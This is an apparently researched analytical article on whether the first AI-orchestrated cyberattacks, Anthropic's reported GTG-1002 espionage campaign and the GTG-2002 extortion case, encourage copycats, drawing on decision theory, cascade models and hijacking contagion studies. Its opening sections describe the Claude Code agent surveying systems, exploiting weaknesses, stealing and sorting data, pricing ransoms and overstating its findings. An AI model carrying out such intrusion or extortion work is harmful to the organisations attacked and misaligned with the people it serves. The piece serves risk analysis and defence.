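# Copycat attacks after the first successful AI-enabled attack

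## What a first success reveals, and the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

A copycat attack takes its motive or method from an earlier attack. Copying matters most after a new kind of attack first succeeds, because until then other attackers can only guess whether it works. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed an espionage campaign that is the usual candidate for the first successful attack in which an AI model did most of the hacking. Anthropic labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. Security researchers disputed parts of the story within a day, and the dispute affects what another attacker could have learned from it.

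### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the company's discovery of the campaign to mid-September. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts, warned the targets and brought in the authorities. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, as an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly, adding that they make plans and adapt when outcomes are uncertain.

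The attackers targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at "as many as four", which would be about 13% of the targets. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not breached the US government.

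People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted what it stole by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for instance to approve the move from surveying systems to breaking in. The company's full report under the same title (2025) gives two worked examples. The machine's work took one to four hours in one and two to six hours in the other, while human review took two to ten minutes and five to twenty minutes, respectively. People therefore accounted for about 5% or less of the time in these examples, below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole. Anthropic based its 80 to 90% estimate of "tactical" work on the volume and tempo of requests, and the figure appears to leave out whatever the attackers did before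 they started.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that China opposes all cyberattacks and accused the United States of using the subject for smears. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

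### Doubts, and Anthropic's answers

Security professionals complained most loudly that Anthropic's report left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that help defenders recognise an intrusion. Investigators usually publish them. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without these traces, defenders could not tell whether the same attackers had broken into their systems too. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account either. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The security news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no reply.

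Other critics doubted how much the AI had contributed. Dan Tentler, a security researcher interviewed for Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), refused to believe that attackers could get these models to work more reliably than anyone else could. Several researchers compared the AI to hacking toolkits that have been around for decades and are useful but never made attacks much worse. Since only a few of the thirty targets were breached, the article also raised the possibility that people working by hand would have done better. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had actually sped up.

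Anthropic itself had supplied some of the grounds for these doubts. It reported that Claude often overstated its findings, and at times gave passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. The day after publication, the company also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in all, often several per second. But one academic quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* thought that the invented findings and the low success rate made the account credible. Another, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model" in which people directed an AI that coordinated the work.

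Anthropic answered in two places. One was CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, in which Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said it had shared indicators of compromise with firms and laboratories that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the public. He also said that the attack was "not fully automatic". People had built the software framework that steered Claude, which was the hardest part of the operation.

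On 17 December 2025, Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress under oath why he blamed China for the campaign. He cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the models made things up, that people had to approve key steps, and that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques.

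Anthropic conceded much of what its critics had said about autonomy but little of what they had said about evidence. It did not name the victims or make the indicators public. Sworn testimony adds weight to its account but does not independently confirm it. Nor does the entry on GTG-1002 in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, because the techniques listed there are drawn from Anthropic's own report. A fair reading is that a skilled and well-funded group did use an AI agent for most of the work in real intrusions, a few of which succeeded. The exact percentage of the work attributed to the AI is much less reliable.

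### First by which definition?

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months earlier in August, had described an AI-run attack in which a single criminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The operation affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic said the AI served as "both a technical consultant and active operator". Claude helped decide which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

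Descriptions of the case that summer already made it sound like a first. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's accompanying summary, said the company believed the criminal had used AI to an "unprecedented degree". Klein told The Verge at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November, Anthropic was describing the same case as one in which humans "remained very much in the loop".

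Both descriptions can be true because they use different measures of autonomy. If autonomy means how rarely a person steps in, the espionage campaign was more autonomous, though Anthropic published no percentage for the extortion case to compare with the campaign's 80 to 90%. If it means which decisions a person hands over, it is less clear which case was more autonomous. The extortionist let Claude make both strategic and tactical choices, while the espionage campaign's operators made the final decisions about what to steal.

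In November 2025, Anthropic therefore claimed only that the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention", and the first in which an AI agent got into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence gathering. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, called it the first documented campaign that was both state-backed and run mainly by an agent. The campaign does not meet the stricter test of an attack conducted by AI from end to end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but finds no report, as of February 2026, of a general-purpose AI system conducting a whole real-world attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), by the AI model host Hugging Face, describes an intrusion in July 2026 as one that an AI system conducted from end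 to end.

The disagreement over which attack was first matters because any count of the attacks that followed needs a starting date. August 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 would each give a different count.

### What a success tells other attackers

A publicly known success can show others that an attack is possible, how to do it, what the attacker gains and how much attention it gets. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign revealed much more about some of these than others.

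A successful attack is an existence proof if it shows that a kind of attack is possible, whether or not it shows how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* (2011) that merely demonstrating that something can be done, such as building a nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that somebody else will try it and succeed, because a capable developer can work out the details. Some evidence of what AI could do in an attack predated GTG-1002. Researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework earlier in 2025, according to CyberScoop. The GTG-1002 campaign added success against real organisations with real defences. How much that influenced other attackers depended on whom they believed, since anyone persuaded by Tentler would have learned little from it.

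Bostrom distinguishes an idea hazard, where a general idea alone creates the risk, from a data hazard, where the risk comes from specifics such as a blueprint. Anthropic's report gave the idea and outlined the phases, but it did not include the attackers' framework, which Klein called the hardest part to build. Anyone who wanted to repeat the campaign therefore still faced a capacity barrier, meaning the skill, money, materials or organisation an attacker needs besides knowing that an attack is possible.

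AI can lower that barrier. The extra speed, scale or capability an attacker gains from using AI is usually called uplift. In his testimony, Graham defines it by comparison with what the same people could have done without the model. His preliminary estimate was that Claude, under one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team. This measures labour saved and does not show whether ten human hackers would have breached more than four targets.

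Almost nothing is known about how much the espionage campaign was worth to its operators, because it gathered intelligence, which has no public price, and Anthropic cut it short. For a profit-seeking criminal, Anthropic's August report on the extortion case was far more informative than its November report on the espionage campaign. The August report described demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and sometimes more, though it did not say what anyone paid.

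Attention can encourage imitators by rewarding attackers who want an audience. It can also bring a method to the notice of people who would never have thought of it, even when the facts were already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and reasons that an adversary facing countless ways to do harm gains a lot from having the search narrowed. GTG-1002 got plenty of attention. Within two weeks, the House Committee on Homeland Security had announced a hearing on what it called a "partially autonomous" operation, in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the attackers wanted publicity. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would have used its own model, "So they did want to be seen." This is a guess about motive, and the trouble the attackers took to hide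 their network is some evidence against it.

News coverage may also lead imitators to overestimate a first success. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that the hackers had breached at least thirty organisations, but Anthropic had said that they tried to breach about thirty and succeeded with a few.

### Imitation or a common cause

If AI-run attacks become more frequent after November 2025, one explanation could be contagion, in which earlier attacks raise the rate of later ones. Another could be a common cause, such as a better or cheaper tool, that leads many attackers to the same method without imitation. Either would produce diffusion, the spread of a method or weapon through a population of possible users by any route. Some routes require no example to copy. Buyers needed only money to get the AI-built ransomware that another criminal in Anthropic's August report sold on internet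 forums for $400 to $1,200.

Copycat attacks can also occur without contagion. If a spy agency reads about GTG-1002 and switches to an AI agent to break into companies it would have broken into anyway, it has carried out a copycat attack without adding to the number of attacks.

The two cases of 2025 show that even when the dates are known, it is hard to tell whether one attack prompted another. Anthropic published the extortion case in August. It detected GTG-1002 in mid-September, within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity, so the group could have read about the extortionist before it struck. But the group's framework must have taken time to build, and Anthropic wrote that the campaign depended on abilities that AI models had barely possessed a year before. A lone criminal and a state group with access to the same new product might well have reached the same idea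 separately. Anthropic called the second case an "escalation" of the first, which implies an order but not that one led to the other. Graham described the campaign as "one data point on a trendline", which fits the view that the attacks had a common cause.

Counting later cases does not by itself show whether attackers copied the 2025 campaign. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and it improved its detection after GTG-1002, so it would probably have found more such attacks even if their number had not changed. Its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), found that the campaign's operating model "has now proliferated" across every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. It adds that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the machinery. An attacker who downloads one may never have heard of GTG-1002, and whoever wrote it may or may not have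 had the campaign in mind.

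## How one success should change an attacker's beliefs, in theory

A person's existing beliefs largely determine whether news of GTG-1002, or of any other first success, moves them to attack. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have theories about how people learn from each other's successes and choices, but these theories differ on how soon imitators should appear, who they will be, and whether a failed attack deters others.

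### When an attack looks worth trying

Suppose an attacker gains a benefit B if an attack succeeds and pays a cost C if it fails. Let p be the attacker's own estimate of the chance of success. The attack is worth trying if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C / (B + C). With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, the threshold is p = 0.2.

Two attackers can both put p at 0.05, far below the threshold, for different reasons. One, the pessimist, thinks the method works about one time in twenty. The other, the doubter, thinks it probably cannot work at all but sees a 10% chance that it works half the time, which also gives 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5).

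Now both hear of a single success. A statistician might write the pessimist's opinion as a Beta(1,19) distribution, which is equivalent to having seen one success and nineteen failures. One more success raises the pessimist's p to two in twenty-one, or 0.095. The doubter can now rule out the possibility that the method never works, so the doubter's p jumps to 0.5. Only the doubter attacks, because the pessimist would need to see four successes in a row to get past 0.2.

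One success therefore matters most to attackers who doubted that the attack was possible at all. Early failures also affect doubters most. Three public failures before any success would lower the pessimist's estimate only to 0.043, but the doubter's to 0.007. A success after that would still raise the doubter's estimate to 0.5.

The result also depends on the stakes. If the benefit were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would be about 0.09, and one success would be just enough to persuade the pessimist to attack too. If it were 20, both would have attacked before hearing any news. A success changes the decision only for people whose threshold lies between their old estimate and their new one. A criminal who risks little more than a banned account has a low C, and may never have needed proof that the attack could work. B should count only what the new method adds to the attacker's next-best option.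 For a spy agency that already breaks into companies by hand, that may be mostly saved labour.

A doubter's new estimate also depends on whether they believe the report. If they think it may be false, and that a false report would be no evidence either way, their new estimate is between 0.05 and 0.5. With the threshold at 0.2, the doubter attacks only if they think the report has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. The dispute over Anthropic's evidence could therefore have affected how many people imitated the campaign, though anyone who had followed the earlier extortion case had less reason to doubt that such attacks were possible.

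### Failures that nobody reports

So far, the two attackers have treated the success as the only attempt. But unlike successes, most failures do not make the news. If a method works 1% of the time and people secretly try it 200 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A single publicised success may therefore show very little about how well the method works.

A slight change to the doubter's opinion shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the doubter still sees a 10% chance that the method works half the time, but otherwise expects it to work 1% of the time instead of never. The starting estimate is then 0.059. It rises to 0.43 if the doubter knows that the success was the only attempt, but only to 0.066 if the doubter knows there were 200 attempts and hears only that at least one worked. In 200 attempts, a method that works 1% of the time has an 87%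 chance of succeeding at least once, and one that works half the time will almost certainly do so, so the report barely helps to tell them apart.

One success still shows that the method can work, however many failures went unreported. The original doubter, who thought that it either never worked or worked half the time, should therefore raise their estimate of its success rate to 0.5.

Secrecy can also bias the record the other way, since spies do not announce their successes and many victims keep quiet. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 was unusual in giving the number of targets as well as the number of breaches. A doubter who took the reported result, at most four breaches among roughly thirty targets, as the success rate would get 0.13 and not attack, while one who counted the campaign as a single success would go ahead. Counting campaigns makes more sense for an attacker whose AI agent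 can work on thirty targets at little extra cost, because a few breaches may make up for all the failures.

The report also disclosed that Anthropic had noticed the attackers and banned their accounts. When a success becomes public because a defender caught it, an imitator should raise their estimate of C as well as p.

### Copying what other people choose

Attackers do not always see outcomes, and may see only that other people on a forum are buying a tool or that a rival gang has changed its methods. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains why sensible people might copy such choices. In an informational cascade, earlier people's choices are such strong evidence that a person does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

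In their basic example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. The first person follows their own hint. If the second person's hint conflicts with that choice, the evidence balances and they toss a coin. If the first two both adopt, the third person should adopt even with a bad hint. From then on, nobody's choice reveals anything about their hint, so everyone else adopts too. Even when the hints are barely better than chance, the probability that no cascade has started after ten people have chosen is less than 0.1%.

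The cascade can easily be wrong. If each hint is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives a 19% chance that everyone ends up making the wrong choice. At 60% accuracy, the chance is about 37%.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion and illustrated it with two restaurants. Diners start out thinking restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 then get a hint that favours B, but the one whose hint favours A chooses first. The second diner's hint cancels out the first's, so the second diner falls back on the starting belief and picks A, and everyone else follows. In Banerjee's model, replaying the same situation could easily produce a different crowd, because so much depends on the first few people. If attackers behave this way, a lack of copycats after one attack is weak evidence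 about whether the next will be copied.

Cascades also break easily, because thousands of people may be acting on the information of only two or three. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a single public signal, even one weaker than one person's private hint, can make people use their own judgement again. Their example is a village in New Mexico where growers took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse.

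Unlike the choices in these models, a publicised success shows both that someone tried an attack and how it turned out. That makes it closer to the public information that can end a cascade, including one in which everyone has refused to try. Bikhchandani and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with hybrid corn in Iowa, where farmers knew about the seed for an average of nine years before planting it.

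The models fit crime imperfectly. Diners can see that a restaurant is empty, but nobody can see the hackers who considered using an AI agent and decided against it. An attacker who forgets about them will think the method is more popular than it is. The models also assume that everyone gets the same payoff, so if the best-informed person goes first, everybody should follow. A skilled state group would then be an ideal leader. But the group may have succeeded because of skills that a lone criminal lacks, so the criminal can't assume that the method will work as well for them.

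### Waiting for someone else to try

An attacker who is unsure whether something works can also wait for others to try it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies groups of people who each choose between a familiar option and an uncertain one and can learn from each other's results. Whoever tries the uncertain option bears the risk, but everyone learns from the result, so people are tempted to let others go first. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing effect, which they called encouragement. People may experiment more now because doing so leads others to join in sooner and produce useful information.

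The version closest to an existence proof comes from Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Here, the uncertain method is either good, in which case successes arrive at random times, or worthless, in which case none ever comes. Everyone sees everyone else's results. One success proves that the method is good, so belief in it jumps to certainty and everybody adopts it. While there is no success, belief sinks according to

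dp = −Kλp(1 − p) dt

where p is now the probability that the method is good, K is the total effort that people are putting into it and λ is the rate at which a good method produces successes. The more people try without success, the faster everyone loses hope.

In this model, people may give up too early. Suppose a good method yields five times as much as the familiar one. Someone who cares only about immediate returns would stop trying the new method once p fell below 0.2. Someone who also values what they might learn would continue to a lower p. If future returns lose value at the same rate as a good method produces successes, one person working alone would stop at p = 0.11, while ten people who shared their gains would continue down to 0.022. But Keller and colleagues found that self-interested people who all behave alike stop where a lone person would. Ten self-interested attackers would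 therefore abandon the method at 0.11, even though the group would gain from continuing to 0.022.

So a good method can go unused for years because nobody wants to pay for the next attempt. Once someone succeeds, perhaps a person with unusual motives or money to waste, everyone who was waiting has reason to try the method.

Encouragement disappears in the model of Keller and colleagues because one success leaves nothing more to learn. Real attacks leave plenty to learn, such as which victims pay and how quickly defenders react, so pioneers might still gain from having imitators. But defenders learn too, and a method may stop working while an attacker waits to see how others fare, which is a reason to attack early. Spies and criminals also hide many of their results, so waiting is less informative than in either model.

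### What else a report can pass on

News of a successful attack can give attackers information about how to carry it out, as well as change their estimate of p. Bostrom distinguishes idea hazards, which come from the general idea of an attack, from data hazards, which come from the specifics needed to carry it out. An existence proof conveys the idea along with evidence that it works, and mainly raises p for people who doubted it. Data helps people who already believed the attack was possible but didn't know how to do it.

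Bostrom adds the template hazard, the danger from a model that others can imitate. The model might be a person, or a firm's processes or structure, and people can imitate it unknowingly. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 described a structure that others could imitate, in which an AI agent did the routine work and people approved a handful of decisions. A reader could copy that division of labour without any of the group's software.

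An attention hazard alerts people to an attack they had never thought of. It does not require anyone to change their estimate of p, so it could arise even after a failed attack, if the failure got enough coverage.

Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the US Department of Energy went to court in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing a writer's conjectures about how the hydrogen bomb worked. The attempt ultimately failed, and it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the conjectures.

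Bostrom lists ways in which true information could do harm, but does not say how common or serious each one is. His categories can help identify what a particular report gave away, but they cannot establish whether the report caused any attacks.

### When skill or materials are the obstacle

These theories would make little difference in practice if most would-be attackers lacked the means to attack. Let q be the chance that a method works in competent hands, and c the chance that a given attacker can carry it out competently. The attacker's overall chance of success is roughly q × c. After a first success, the doubter's q is 0.5, but if c is only 0.1, the overall chance is 0.05. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so the doubter doesn't attack. The first success would persuade the doubter to attack only if c were above 0.4.

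The best-known evidence that c can stay low comes from nuclear weapons. The sociologist MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi presented it in a 1995 article that later became a chapter of MacKenzie's book. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words.

Even the inventors of the atomic bomb underestimated how much of this knowledge they would need. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought "three experienced men" and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing it. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks.

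Later programmes that tried to copy the bomb found it difficult. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the American design in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan, which American officials said had received a proven design from China, reportedly took several years to master one part of it. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and cameras from Western companies but had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

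This evidence has weaknesses, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi point out themselves. All these countries had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so the years they took do not measure the difficulty of design alone. The weapons designers interviewed for the research stressed the importance of judgement and experience, but they had an interest in saying so while governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The copies were slow to build but not unreliable, since each country's first test seems to have worked. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

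MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that proof that a bomb could be built changed what governments did, even though it did not teach them how to build one. According to their account, Soviet intelligence knew about Western research on the bomb by September 1941, but the Soviet programme stayed modest until 1945, when it became a top priority after the Americans used the bomb on Japan. They attribute the change partly to proof that the task was feasible and partly to the threat the Soviet Union now saw from the West. Britain's test in 1952 helped convince the French that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb, and France committed to a programme two years later.

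The Soviet scientists also saved effort because they knew what had worked. They could concentrate on plutonium at first instead of rushing to develop uranium at the same time. An existence proof can therefore raise c a little as well as q, because it shows imitators which approaches to leave alone.

Even so, the nuclear cases suggest that belief mainly affects who starts a program, and that finishing one depends on capacity, as does how long it takes. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins by listing what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb, including nuclear material, chemists, processing plants, money and somewhere to test. Someone who wants to repeat an AI-run hacking campaign needs far less. Much of the difficult work in GTG-1002 went into software, which is explicit knowledge in the strictest sense, so anyone who obtains a working copy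 can run it without rebuilding it. Attackers still need some judgement, for instance to notice when the AI has invented a password. But the barrier to repeating the attack can fall quickly once someone publishes the software, whereas publication does much less to lower the barrier to casting plutonium.

### What each theory predicts

The theories can all explain a rise in attacks after a famous success. They differ more in the details.

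| Theory | When attacks should rise | Who should imitate | What failures should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating beliefs | Soon after a first success, with less effect from later ones | People who had the means but doubted that the attack was possible | Discourage doubters until the first success, and afterwards lower estimates of how reliable the method is |
| Cascades | In sudden bursts that depend on a few early choices | People with little information of their own | End the burst quickly, if they are public |
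| Waiting for others | After a lull, with a jump at the first clear success | People who already knew of the method and were holding back | Gradually persuade everyone to give up, and faster if many people are trying |
| Attention | When coverage peaks, even if the attack happened much earlier | People who had never considered the method | Little to deter anyone, and they may recruit people if they get enough coverage |
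| Limited capacity | After a delay that depends on how long the skills or materials take to acquire, or never | Groups that already have most of what they need | Show persistent groups what they still have to learn |

It can be hard to tell whether a first success influences attackers by changing their beliefs or by drawing their attention, since it usually gets more coverage than later ones. Failures are more informative because they should not make anyone more optimistic, so if heavily publicised failures lead to more attacks, attention is probably the cause. A long series of dated attempts that includes the failures, such as the record of aircraft hijackings, is therefore better evidence than a few famous successes. Testing the capacity argument requires comparing would-be users with very different resources, as researchers can with armed drones.

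If the rise in attacks instead has a common cause, such as a better AI model, it should follow the model's release rather than news of the first success, and should appear mainly among people with access to the model. A new model can change beliefs even before anyone has shown that an attack can succeed. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that the possibility that circumstances had changed could be enough to break a cascade. If every attempt with last year's model failed, a hacker may reasonably think those failures are weak evidence about the new one.

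Sometimes it makes no sense to ask whether the tool or the example caused an attack. If a better AI model raises the doubter's c from 0.1 to 0.5 before any success, when q is 0.05, the overall chance is still only 0.025. A success without the better model gives 0.05. The two together give 0.25, which is above the threshold. This attacker would not have attacked if either the news or the model had been missing, so any division of the blame between them would be arbitrary.

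## Timing studies of hijackings and mass shootings

Between 1968 and 1972, people hijacked or tried to hijack 137 flights boarded in the United States, about one every two weeks. According to Post45's *Extraordinary Renditions*, which uses figures from Robert Holden's work, 111 of the attempts were for transport, and 90 flights ended up in Cuba. The records date both failed and successful hijackings, so researchers can check whether attempts became more common after each kind of outcome.

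### How a self-exciting process works

Researchers who suspect that attacks set off other attacks often use a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process. This is a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In a common version, the expected rate of attacks at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ Rβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all earlier attacks, which happened at times tᵢ.

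The background rate, μ, is the rate of attacks that would have happened without any example to follow. Each earlier attack adds a triggering term, whose size depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of further attempts that one attempt directly sets off. The effect fades at the decay rate, β, so about 37% of it is left after 1/β days.

Suppose the background rate is two attacks per 100 days, R is 0.5 and 1/β is 30 days. Right after an attack, the rate jumps to 3.7 per 100 days. If no other attack follows, it falls to 2.6 after 30 days and 2.1 after 90. Over the whole period, the extra risk adds up to half an attack.

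Triggered attacks can trigger others. If each attack directly triggers an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), one spontaneous attack leads on average to half an attack, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) = 2 attacks including the original. Half of all attacks are therefore triggered. In a long record with R below 1, the share of triggered attacks equals R. Forecasters want to know R because attacks tend to multiply when it is above 1, until something changes.

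Researchers fit the model by finding the values of μ, R and β that make the observed dates most probable. Porter and White (2012), in *Self-Exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorist Activity*, also consider a form in which the effect builds for some weeks before it decays, rather than decaying at once, which makes sense if imitators need time to prepare.

### Hijackings in the United States, 1968 to 1972

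Holden's *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986) applied a model of this kind to the American hijackings and let successes and failures have different effects. A hijacking counted as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination or parachuted out, and were not killed or arrested as soon as they landed. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, summarise the results:

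| | Transport hijackings | Extortion hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Further attempts set off by each success | 0.75 | 2 |
| Median delay | 60 days | 44 days |
| Share of all attempts explained this way | 53% | 85% |
| Further attempts set off by each failure | None found | None found |

Successful hijackings led only to more attempts of the same type. A successful hijacking to Cuba led to more attempts to reach Cuba, and a successful ransom led to more ransom demands. Holden found no sign that hijackings abroad influenced American hijackers, although American hijackings seemed to encourage extortion hijackings in other countries.

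Since only successes set off further attempts, R is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts each success set off. R should also equal the share of attempts that were triggered. Dividing that share by the number of attempts per success, both from the table, gives an implied success rate of about 0.71 for transport (0.53 / 0.75) and 0.43 for extortion (0.85 / 2). Each successful extortion set off more than one further attempt, but R stayed below 1 because more than half of the attempts failed.

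With 111 transport attempts and 26 others, these rates imply an overall success rate of about 65%. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) shows 91 successes in 147 attempts on US-registered aircraft in the same five years, or 62%, which is close given that the two counts cover slightly different sets of flights. The official figures do not give separate totals for transport and extortion, but most of the cases they label as extortion failed, so 0.43 may be too high. If the real rate was nearer 0.3, two attempts per success would give an R of 0.6 instead of 0.85.

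The extortion result is also based on very few cases. A success rate of 0.43 among 26 attempts means about eleven successes, so a few hijackers acting for unrelated reasons could have changed the estimate a lot.

### D. B. Cooper and the parachute hijackers

The best-known of these successes was on 24 November 1971, when a man who became known as D. B. Cooper hijacked a flight from Portland to Seattle. He threatened to blow up the plane, collected $200,000 and parachuted out on a later leg, and nobody has found him.

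Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), counted seventeen more attempts in which the hijacker demanded both a ransom and a parachute. None of the hijackers got away. Police caught five after they had jumped and eight who never jumped, shot three dead, and shot and captured one more. The eleven who went to prison received an average sentence of 43 years.

Hijackers' sudden interest in parachutes after D.B. Cooper's jump in November 1971 looks like strong evidence of imitation. The Boeing 727 he jumped from had been in airline service since 1964, and hijackings had been frequent since 1968, so no newly available tool could explain the change. The Conversation's *D.B. Cooper, the changing nature of hijackings* points out that Cooper may not have survived, but that the possibility he had succeeded was enough to inspire imitators.

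It is harder to say how many of the seventeen copied Cooper directly, because that depends on what counts as a success. Frederick Hahneman jumped over Honduras in 1972 with $303,000, and Martin McNally's hijacking that June "almost worked", according to Oxford University Press (2023). Police caught Hahneman soon afterwards and McNally eventually, so Landes counted both hijackings as failures. The Federal Aviation Administration counted them as successes because both men got off their planes with nobody waiting to arrest them.

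Under the official definition of success, later jumpers could have inspired some of the attempts. If each success sets off two attempts and R is 0.85, one success should lead, directly and indirectly, to 2 / (1 − 0.85), or about thirteen attempts. That is not far from seventeen, but it isn't an independent test, because Holden's estimates drew on the same hijackings. Under Landes's definition, Cooper's hijacking was the only success, so if failures set off no attempts, all seventeen must have followed his example.

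Cooper may have been an imitator himself. Twelve days earlier, Paul Cini had hijacked an Air Canada flight and demanded money, intending to escape by parachute, but the crew overpowered him as he prepared to jump. According to Crime Library, an FBI investigator believed that Cooper had borrowed the plan from Cini, but this is only a guess because nobody knows who Cooper was. If the investigator was right, the most influential success of the period was a copy of a failed foreign attempt, although Holden found that neither failures nor foreign hijackings had any effect on Americans.

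Copying Cooper's method did not greatly increase the total number of hijackings. American aircraft suffered 27 attempts in 1970, 27 in 1971 and 31 in 1972. Landes found that the share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, as people learned how Cuba treated those who arrived. Some would-be hijackers may have switched to Cooper's method, though this seems unlikely for people who wanted to live in Cuba. Another possibility is that the total would have fallen without Cooper's example.

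### A longer record of hijackings

Dugan and colleagues compiled a much larger dataset of 1,101 attempts around the world between 1931 and 2003. Their statistical analysis covers the 826 attempts up to 1985 for which they had enough detail. They used a hazard model rather than a Hawkes process. The hazard is the chance that the next attempt comes on a given day if it has not come already. They asked which features of the latest hijackings, and which security measures, raised or lowered it.

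To test for contagion, they took each hijacking with the two before it and calculated what proportion had succeeded and how close together the three had been. The hazard rose after several successes in quick succession. By their formula, three successes within ten days would raise it by about 8% compared with three failures in the same period, a small effect next to Holden's. The effect was statistically significant for the whole set and for flights from outside the United States, but not for flights from American airports, the ones Holden had studied. The estimate for American flights was just as large, so the smaller number of cases may explain the lack of significance.

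Dugan and colleagues conclude that only successes are contagious, because they found that two attempts close together made another less likely unless they had succeeded. Their published coefficients seem to show the opposite. The coefficient on the number of days since the previous attempt is −0.004, so a longer gap goes with a lower hazard of another attempt, about 11% lower for an extra 30 days. Unless they coded the variable differently from how they describe it, attempts of all kinds came in clusters, and the claim that failures have no effect depends mainly on Holden.

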